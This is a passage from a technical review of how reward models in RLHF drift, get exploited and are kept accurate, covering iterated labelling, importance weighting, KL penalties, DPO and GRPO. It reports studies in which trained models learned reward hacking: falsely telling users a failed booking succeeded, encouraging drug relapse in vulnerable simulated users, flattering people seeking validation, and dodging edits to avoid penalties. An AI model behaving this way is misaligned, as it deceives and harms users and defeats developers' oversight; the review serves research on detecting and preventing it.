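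The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, but silence is often the right choice for a tool that interrupts people as they type, whereas someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug needs an edit at some point. Composer's editing rate fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

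Meta's reaction models had the opposite flaw, favouring long answers over clarifying questions. Neither company's reward reliably identified when a question would help the user.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to detect. A model that hacks its reward in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't getting done, so each hack helps developers find a flaw to fix. This argument is plausible for programmers, who can usually tell when an agent has not made an edit. It is weaker for tasks where users cannot see what went wrong.

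### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users, because experiments on real people with models that might manipulate them would be unethical. Training started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the latest version of the model held thousands of new conversations, and another model rated them from the user's point of view. The highest-rated conversations became positive training examples and the lowest-rated became negative ones.

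In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. The users could not see the tool and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned an error. After a few rounds, the model often said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs again. They gave better ratings when it encouraged these urges, and it learned to do so.

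Not every user would realistically reward such encouragement, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. It described these users, within their conversations, as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%.

A share this small can be enough because the policy can respond differently to different prompts. If the prompt shows that a user is likely to reward encouragement, encouragement scores highest, however rare such users are, as long as there are enough of them for the model to learn the pattern. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as before training.

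Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety data made little difference in the therapy task, even at 75% of the training data, although it improved scores on the standard tests. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it then steered users away from booking, which the filter often missed. In the therapy task, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them, apparently by extrapolating from borderline examples that had passed the filter.

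These experiments show how training on a flawed signal can affect a model, but they don't measure how common such signals are. Williams and colleagues used language models as simulated users and told them how to react, and they concede that some of the behaviour was unrealistic. Their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give such feedback, provided they do so in a recognisable way. The results also held for larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

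The therapy model could identify susceptible users from what they wrote. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users don't reveal what they want to hear. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying only the share of users who privately wanted to be told they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides who was at fault.

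Each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the rate at which the model told at-fault posters they had done nothing wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points. With none, the rate stayed at about its original 34%. The trained model could still tell the two kinds of poster apart, but it was more willing to take anyone's side. Asking for honesty barely helped, since across the main runs the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who didn't.

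When users stated their wishes during training, the model gave approval mostly to those who wanted it, much as the therapy model did. The two studies suggest that the same feedback can produce targeted or general flattery, depending on how much the prompt reveals about the user. General flattery is easier to notice, but Zhang and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests missed it too.

### Does frequent retraining solve the problem?

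Fresh data help with distribution shift, both in the reward model and in the training prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons up to November 2024 agreed with 61.9% of the comparisons in the next batch, collected by late December. A version trained with that batch agreed with 74.2%. The team also trained the same policy twice, once on prompts from the latest model's conversations and once on prompts from earlier models. Active users did 10.6% more with the product when the policy was trained on the newer prompts.

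New labels correct a reward model only where its scores differ from users' ratings. If the model scores a letter of advice too highly and people give it a thumbs-up because it flatters them, the next round of feedback will confirm the mistake. The simulated booking and therapy users did this in every round.

Users also sometimes give high ratings to conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that someone was being persecuted or by scripting all of a user's romantic messages. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and the severe forms occurred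 in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Still, a reward based on these ratings could encourage such responses, and collecting newer ratings would not necessarily change that.

Frequent updates can make a biased signal more harmful. Suppose flattering letters get a reward 0.1 points higher than frank ones, the KL penalty has weight β = 1, and 10% of letters are flattering. One full update raises the share to only 10.9%, which an A/B test against the previous version could easily miss. If the KL penalty always measures distance from the latest version, the next update starts from 10.9% and multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor again. After a week of updates every five hours, the share would be about 75%. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model instead, the share would stay at 10.9%. Developers can also catch this drift by comparing each new version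 with a much older one.

Composer learned both hacks even though its data were almost entirely on-policy. Cursor's own monitoring revealed at least one of them, and Cursor fixed both by changing how it calculated the reward. OpenAI withdrew its update because of complaints and internal checks, even though its A/B results had favoured the launch. Both companies needed information from outside the reward. Once a company has that information, a short cycle lets it release a correction quickly.

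A short cycle also limits which reactions a developer can use. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours at a time, which will make feedback rarer but more informative because users will be judging finished work.

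## How can a reward model be kept accurate while the policy changes?

Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours because its users supply new reactions for free. Most developers must pay for new judgements and want to get as much as possible from each one. They can collect judgements of the policy's current responses, adapt the reward model using labels they already have, or limit how far the policy moves from the responses the reward model was trained on.

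### Fresh labels on current responses

The most direct way to keep a reward model accurate is to have people compare the policy's latest responses, then retrain the reward model on those comparisons. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, Anthropic did it repeatedly for its assistant in 2022, and Meta did it for Llama 2 in 2023. An iterative version of GRPO also retrains its reward model as the policy changes.

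Retraining the reward model on new comparisons tends to help less each time. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced annotators and compared new responses to 1,000 instructions. The reward models became more robust and the policy's gold score rose, but most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimization.

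Training each reward model on the labels from every round so far gave the best results. A reward model trained only on the latest labels may score older kinds of response inaccurately, and the policy can start producing those again. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but gave up earlier progress, while other starting points often failed to undo overoptimization from the first rounds.

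At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how much depends on when developers collect labels and which responses they ask about. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses for each prompt, and compared four methods:

| Method | Responses compared | When the models change |
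|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the original policy | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest round's policy | Every 25,600 choices, with both models retrained from the start on all the data |
| Online | Two of 16 from the current policy, picked at random | Every 64 choices, with small updates to both models |
| Uncertainty-guided | The most informative two of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 choices, as in the online method |

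The fourth method attaches 100 small networks to the reward model to find the most informative pair of responses. Each network estimates the probability that one response will beat the other, and the method requests a label for the pair whose estimates vary most. If all 100 networks give response A a 90% chance, the label will probably change little. The same is true if they all give it 50%, because they all predict that the two responses are about equally good. But if half give it 90% and the other half 10%, many of the networks must be badly wrong, and the label helps to show which.

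In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. The team traced no single cause but found that adding a small positive constant to each response's score in the policy update fixed the problem. The method computes this score by subtracting one half from the reward model's probability that the response beats its rival, so a response with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. With a constant of 0.05, they would get +0.25 and −0.15, so training would push the better response up harder than it pushed the worse one down.

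With the uncertainty-guided method, fewer than 20,000 choices produced as high a win rate against the original policy as 200,000 choices did with the offline method. This is a gain of more than ten times within the range of the experiment. The paper's headline figure of 1,000 times is an extrapolation. The team fitted the same formula to both methods,

win rate after n choices = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

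with different values of a and b for each. The fitted curves predict that a million choices with the uncertainty-guided method would match a billion with the offline one. The offline data stop at 200,000 choices, so that curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep climbing towards 100%. If either levels off first, the real gain could be much smaller or much larger.

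A simulator made all of these choices in place of people. It scored both responses in each pair with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability, and drew a choice at random with that probability. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model much larger than the policy so that the simulated preferences would be complex, like human preferences. But they also used this model to calculate the final win rates, so the results have the same limits as other experiments with a gold model.

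The tenfold gain also combines several changes, since the best method used fresher responses and more informative questions than the offline one, and had the added constant. The periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one, so the choice of questions does not explain the whole gain. The schedule would be demanding with human annotators, because 20,000 choices make about 310 batches, and the policy must learn from each batch before it can write the responses for the next.

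### Getting more from old labels

A developer who cannot afford new labels can refit the reward model to the old ones, giving more weight to those that matter for the current policy. This importance weighting restored accuracy in the toy problem that Ackermann and colleagues built. For language models, they weight each preference pair by how much more likely the current policy π_i is to write both responses than the original policy π_1 was:

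weight = [π_i(A | x) × π_i(B | x)] / [π_1(A | x) × π_1(B | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the policy that wrote the pair to write one letter of advice, and twice as likely to write the other, the pair has a weight of 6. If it is half as likely to write each of them, the weight is 1/4. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss would give a reward model as good for the current policy as one fitted to labels on that policy's own responses.

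Real datasets are far too small for this weighting. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes per token compound. If the current policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole response becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely, and a few such pairs would dominate the fit. The team reduced the differences between the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that would have counted a million times as much as another then counts only 1.4% more.

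In the language experiments, the team trained the policy for a stage of 100,000 samples, refitted the reward model with new weights, and made the current policy the reference for the KL penalty before continuing. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
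|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% |
| Corrected, two stages | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% |
| Corrected, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% |

The corrected method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on every model. It took about 19% more computing time in the one case measured. On a chatbot dataset, the gain from three stages was only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both annotator and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

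These are large gains, but the weighting may not have caused most of them. In a separate run on the smallest model, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further. Lowering β alone also helped, but less than the full method.

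The remaining 4 points came with the refitted reward models. But the ablations do not include a reward model refitted with equal weights, and the flattened weights were close to equal. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models fitted to the same data can make different mistakes, so replacing the one the policy has learned to exploit might help even without weighting.

Unlabelled responses from the current policy can also help. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues noticed that after PPO their reward model gave nearly the same score to both responses in most new pairs. Their method first adjusts a copy of the reward model so that its scores for new responses spread further apart. It then computes the change that would make this copy fit the old human labels better, and applies that change to the original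 reward model. In effect, the reward model learns more from old pairs that also help it separate the new responses.

Human judges compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter policies with one trained only by imitation. For harmlessness, they preferred the new policy on 48% of prompts after one round, 72% after three, and 68% after four. For summaries, their preference for it peaked at 77% after the fourth round and fell to 69% after the fifth. Each comparison used 100 prompts, so the falls are only suggestive.

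A reward model could spread its scores for new letters further apart without becoming more accurate, for example by separating the letters by length alone. Both methods also require the old labels to contain what the reward model needs to learn.

### Training the reward model on its own judgements

Some human judgements can be reused to label new responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a judge to write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. A separate reward model scored these critiques. Part of the data included human critiques, so another language model could label each new critique by comparing it with the human one. The reward model that kept learning from these labels stayed accurate throughout training, while a frozen copy became steadily less accurate. The method worked because the human critique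 of a pair stays relevant whatever the judge writes about that pair.

Other methods use no human judgements beyond those that trained the first reward model. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a way for the policy and the reward model to improve each other. The reward model ranks the policy's responses, and DPO trains the policy on the rankings. The reward model then trains on pairs of answers, one from the new policy and one from the old, with the new policy's answer labelled as better.

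Mutual-Taught raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, although it used more of the data to train the policy. A different policy, Mistral 7B, also did better with the updated reward model, reaching 46.8% instead of 42.0%.

The labels are right only if training has improved the policy. In the first worked example of exponential reweighting, training at β = 1 raised the share of overrated responses from 1% to 17%. If a developer then pairs new responses with old ones, the new policy supplies the overrated response in 95% of the pairs that contain one overrated and one ordinary response. Mutual-Taught would label the overrated response as better in that 95%, strengthening the mistake.

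The method discards pairs for which the current reward model clearly prefers the old answer, but this filter cannot catch a response that the reward model overrates. The team warns of overoptimization if the rounds continue indefinitely.

SAVE, a method from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), relies even more heavily on the reward model's own scores. It adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above this prediction as good examples and those below it as bad ones, but leaves out unclear cases early in training. The reward model then learns to score the two groups further apart.

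Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after extra training on an existing preference dataset. The gain depended on the details of the method. Pairing just the highest- and lowest-scoring responses raised accuracy to only 76.1%. If both responses are correct, this simpler method still forces their scores apart and trains the reward model to base scores on superficial differences. Replacing the learned prediction with the plain average score of the group lowered accuracy to 68.6%.

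SAVE's labels add no new information about what people want, because they follow entirely from the reward model's existing scores. They can still be useful because they concentrate training on responses that the policy now writes, and training on clear cases can improve the reward model's scores on unclear ones. A reward model built from a language model may also contain much information about what makes an answer correct that training on preference labels did not teach it to use.

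Mutual-Taught adds the assumption that newer answers are better, and its results suggest where this holds. On RewardBench, its reward model gained 9.3 points on reasoning but changed little on chat and safety. The team attributes this to the policy already being strong at reasoning, so that it provided better training pairs. For letters of advice, where a reward model may have learned to favour flattery, neither method can detect the error.

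### Limiting how far the policy moves

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more than stopping training early would, and Fluri and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when the reward model badly overrates rare responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's protection depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger.

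A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed if that probability falls at least as fast as an exponential, as it does in the normal distribution.

Suppose a policy copies the reference model except that, with probability 1/t, it writes a response with a reward of t. This adds about one point to the average reward, whatever the value of t. If the reference model writes such a response with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly

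(1/t) × log((1/t) / q)

With a light tail such as q = e^(−t), the divergence stays close to 1 however large t becomes. With a heavy tail such as q = 1/t³, it is 0.014 when t is 1,000 and 0.00003 when t is a million. The policy can therefore gain reward with almost no divergence by very occasionally writing a response with an enormous error. Nearly all its responses stay the same, so its true quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

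The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, the true quality of the policy that maximizes the objective rises without limit as β falls towards zero, if quality has no upper limit. But real errors are often related to quality, as when flattery makes a letter of advice both worse and more popular.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did at OpenAI in 2019. If the divergence cannot grow, the policy may get more reward by making its rare errors more extreme and letting ordinary quality fall.

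The team also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model were close to normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1% of responses would have added less than 0.03 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although future ones might not be.

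A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but this does not prevent ordinary reward hacking. In the earlier worked examples, no response scored above 3, and quality still collapsed when β was small.

An ensemble of reward models that make different mistakes can limit the damage from any one model's errors. Suppose three reward models each give a frank letter a score of 2, but give a flattering letter scores of 5, 1 and 1. Averaging selects the flattering letter, because its average is 2.33. A more cautious rule, worst-case optimisation, uses the lowest score, which is 2 for the frank letter and 1 for the flattering one, so it selects the frank letter. Neither rule helps if all three models overrate flattery.

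Wolf and colleagues built their ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. They also tried averaging the models' parameters into a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than one member. Some overoptimization remained with every variant. Asghari and colleagues instead used an ensemble of 100 small networks that share most of their parameters with the reward model and so add well under 5% to its size. When the networks disagree, the method collects a label, which can correct the reward model's mistake rather than just avoid it.

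The simplest limit is early stopping, in which the developer saves copies of the policy during training and keeps the best one. Choosing the best copy requires a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model. In the offline method, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy every 160 batches and chose the copy with the highest win rate on 1,000 separate prompts, as judged by the simulator that stood in for people. Mutual-Taught instead chooses between copies with the same reward model used to train them, and ends the process when the best copy wins less than 60% of comparisons with its predecessor. That rule detects when the reward has stopped rising, but quality may have started to fall long before then.

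Stopping early also gives up any improvement that might have come later. Asghari and colleagues got a worse policy by stopping ordinary online training before it collapsed than by adding the constant and training for longer.

### Training without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to keep accurate. It starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, π = π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z, and solves this formula for the reward:

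r(y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. The first term is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for responses that the policy writes more often than the reference model does and negative for those it writes less often. DPO fits this implicit reward to preference pairs with the usual loss:

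loss = −log sigmoid(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected)

Suppose β = 0.1 and training makes the chosen response 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response 1/148 as likely. Their implicit rewards are then about +0.5 and −0.5. With a gap of one point, these rewards give the chosen response a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Lowering the loss changes the policy directly, so there is no second model to train and no need to generate responses during training.

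This means DPO takes little compute, but the preference pairs stay the same while the policy moves away from them. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO got worse with longer training. In their summarisation experiments, it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on the two smaller models and better on the two larger ones. It also did better than the reinforcement learning methods when labels were scarce.

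Developers can run DPO repeatedly if they have a way to label the new responses. The policy's implicit reward could label them without a separate reward model, but it would need to be accurate on unfamiliar responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with conventional reward models fitted to the same preference pairs, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On test data similar to the training data, the two performed about equally well, with the conventional reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On data from other sources, the conventional model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate in the worst case. The implicit reward also did worse when only the prompts or only the responses changed.

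That difference affects the final policy. Lin and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model that won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 after one round of DPO, and trained it for two more rounds. Its win rate rose to 11.1% when they used the implicit reward to judge responses, and to 13.9% when they used a conventional reward model. One proposed explanation is that the implicit reward depends on how well the model can write good responses, which is harder than recognising them.

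Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on the offline method but was not competitive with their online method that used a reward model. This result covers only the approaches they tried, and other researchers have reported promising results from updating the policy directly.

Still, their online method shows that a reward model can contribute extra training pairs even when every human judgement comes from the same labels. After each batch of 64 choices, the method trains the policy on the 64 labelled pairs. It also trains on pairs that the reward model selects from the other responses and from the responses to 64 new prompts. About three-quarters of the pairs in each policy update therefore have no label from the simulator.

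## When can GRPO be run without a reward model?

GRPO removes PPO's value model, but it still needs a reward model, a verifier or a judge to score every response. Some descriptions suggest that GRPO, like DPO, also does away with the reward model. For example, a review titled *DeepSeek* (2025) describes GRPO as replacing the value model with rewards for accuracy and format, although a value model and a reward do different jobs.

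### What PPO's value model does

PPO's value model, also called a critic, predicts the final reward while a response is still incomplete. Suppose the policy is answering the prime-number question and has correctly listed the primes below 20. The value model might then predict a final reward of 0.9. If the response ends in 77 and earns a reward of 1, the reward is slightly higher than predicted, so training makes the remaining tokens slightly more likely. If it ends in 78 and earns 0, the reward is much lower than predicted, so training makes them much less likely. The reward minus the predicted reward is called the advantage.

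The value model learns its predictions from the rewards, so it cannot replace them. It also takes a lot of memory and compute, because it is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on reasoning models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds that predicting the final reward from a partial response is especially hard when responses contain long reasoning, because the policy may later correct a mistake or abandon a good start.

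GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected score. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), this roughly halves the memory and compute needed for training. Replacing the reward model with a verifier is a separate decision. InstructGPT used PPO with a reward model, and Tülu 3 used it with a verifier. DeepSeek, which developed GRPO, has used GRPO with both.

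GRPO's main benefit over PPO is convenience. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual setting of λ, which controls how much the advantage relies on the value model's predictions partway through a response. With λ = 1, which relies on them least, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO.

### The formula and two worked groups

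For a group of responses with rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then maximises the average over the group of

min(ratio × A_i, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ratio is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. It starts at 1 and changes as training updates the policy. The clip function limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy. If ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good response becomes 1.2 times as likely, or a bad one 0.8 times as likely. The original version of GRPO applies this limit to each token separately.

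Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so training shifts probability from the six wrong responses to the two correct ones. The advantages would be the same if correct responses earned 10 points, as in Tülu 3, instead of 1.

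If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the policy. (Developers add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) For a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the chance that all eight responses are wrong is 0.99^8, or about 92%.

A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so it almost always produces some signal, but that signal may be worthless. If it scores two letters of advice at 2.01 and six at 1.99, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, as if two letters were right and six were wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small, possibly random differences count as much as large ones.

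### GRPO was first used with a reward model

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. The policy wrote 64 responses to each question, and a reward model scored them. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school-level problems in GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH.

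Shao and colleagues could already check final answers with a rule, and they used this rule to label the reward model's training data. The reward model was therefore an imperfect copy of the rule. They argue that its graded scores were useful because they let GRPO reinforce some responses more than others. Their evidence is that GRPO did better than a method that used the rule directly, reinforced all correct responses equally and ignored wrong ones. But GRPO also makes wrong responses less likely, which could explain the improvement even if the reward model didn't help.

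DeepSeekMath also warns that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy. Its iterative version of GRPO continues training the reward model on the policy's new responses, mixing in 10% of the earlier data. It then makes the current policy the reference for the KL penalty and resumes training the policy. Over two rounds, accuracy improved on both benchmarks, mostly in the first round.

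Retraining the reward model was relatively cheap because the rule could label new responses without human annotators. But if a rule can label every new response, a developer can use it directly as the reward instead of training a reward model and keeping it up to date.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: 10,400 steps with rules

DeepSeek did this a year later with R1-Zero. It took a 671-billion-parameter model that had no post-training and trained it only by reinforcement learning with GRPO. One part of the reward checked the answer by comparing it with a reference or running code against tests. The other checked that the response put its reasoning and answer between the right markers.

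Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length after step 8,200, which caused a clear jump in accuracy.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have used more compute and complicated the process. R1-Zero's KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy. The policy could therefore move far from where it started, which would have been risky with a learned reward model.

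### DeepSeek-R1: 400 steps with preferences

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its training also included no writing tasks or open-ended questions. To make a more useful product, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages of imitation and reinforcement learning. The final stage used verifiers for reasoning tasks and two reward models for other requests.

DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and chose the data so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. It trained the reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

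Despite these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. A chart in the paper's supplement shows this happening with the helpfulness reward model. As training continues, the reward trends upwards while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

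Codeforces solutions are checked by running tests, so the chart's measure doesn't share the reward model's mistakes. The chart shows that the policy lost an ability the reward model did not measure, but not whether people would have liked its everyday answers less.

R1 itself avoided this loss. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 before and after its final stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before final stage | R1 |
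|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, general requests | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, difficult user requests | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The final stage added about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 on ArenaHard, but under 2 on AIME. Some of the ArenaHard gain may come from the choice of reward, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's own judging instructions. In January 2025, R1 also shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models.

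R1-Zero's run was 26 times as long as R1's training with preference rewards. The two runs had different starting points and tasks, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it shows how differently DeepSeek treated verifiable and preference rewards. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes scaling up reinforcement learning without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

These runs suggest that a developer can run GRPO without a reward model when a program can check responses accurately and with little compute, the policy sometimes succeeds, and the check covers what the developer wants.

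### Can a program check the answers at reasonable cost?

DeepSeek chose tasks for R1-Zero that were easy to check. The mathematics questions had a number, expression or equation as the answer, and the science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A program that checks answers is not automatically a safe reward, because exponential reweighting would also multiply responses that a faulty verifier wrongly accepts.

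The check also has to be fast. If testing each response took ten minutes, R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses would have needed almost 900,000 hours of testing. Because software engineering tasks are slow to check, DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on them for R1, and R1 improved only modestly at them.

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had made this kind of testing practical on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training on 24,667 coding tasks built from problems reported on GitHub and the changes that fixed them. DeepSeek accepted a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing tests to fail.

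Reusing responses for several updates also saves money, but each update moves the policy further from the one that generated them. When training V3.2, DeepSeek therefore ignored responses with negative advantages if the current policy had become much less likely to generate them. DeepSeek found that this made some training runs more stable.

### Does the policy ever succeed?

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses gives no signal is

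p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all the responses are correct, and the second is the chance that all are wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of 8, 44% of the groups would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many samples. For 11% of the problems, no group size would have helped, because the model got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong.

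Groups that give no signal can stop training entirely. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but began to learn with 1,000. This may be because a larger set is more likely to include prompts with both good and bad responses, but the paper does not report how many groups gave no signal.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct response and the model's relative performance. These failures may hold training back, but a weaker model would also fail more problems, so the correlation does not show which is the cause.

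Reinforcement learning may also serve mainly to make the policy more consistent on problems it can already solve. Shao and colleagues found that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several responses but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was correct. That result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and a fairly short training run, so it does not establish a general limit.

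Developers have several ways to get more useful groups:

- **Filtering:** DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and samples replacements.
- **Choosing prompts in advance:** *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates which prompts will produce a mixture of right and wrong responses, before the policy has written any.
- **Giving part of the solution:** On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Starting the response with part of a reference solution made many of the others learnable. For the prime-number question, the policy might receive the list of primes and only have to add them up.
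- **Removing impossible tasks:** For one set of automatically generated tasks, DeepSeek kept only those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417.

Partial credit can help too. In the study of small search agents, a reward for exact matches was the worst of three rewards in every run, even when the agents were evaluated by exact matches. The best reward gave credit for the words an answer shared with the reference. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Curie" gets 0.67 instead of 0. A program still computes this reward, but a nearly correct answer can score higher than a completely wrong one.

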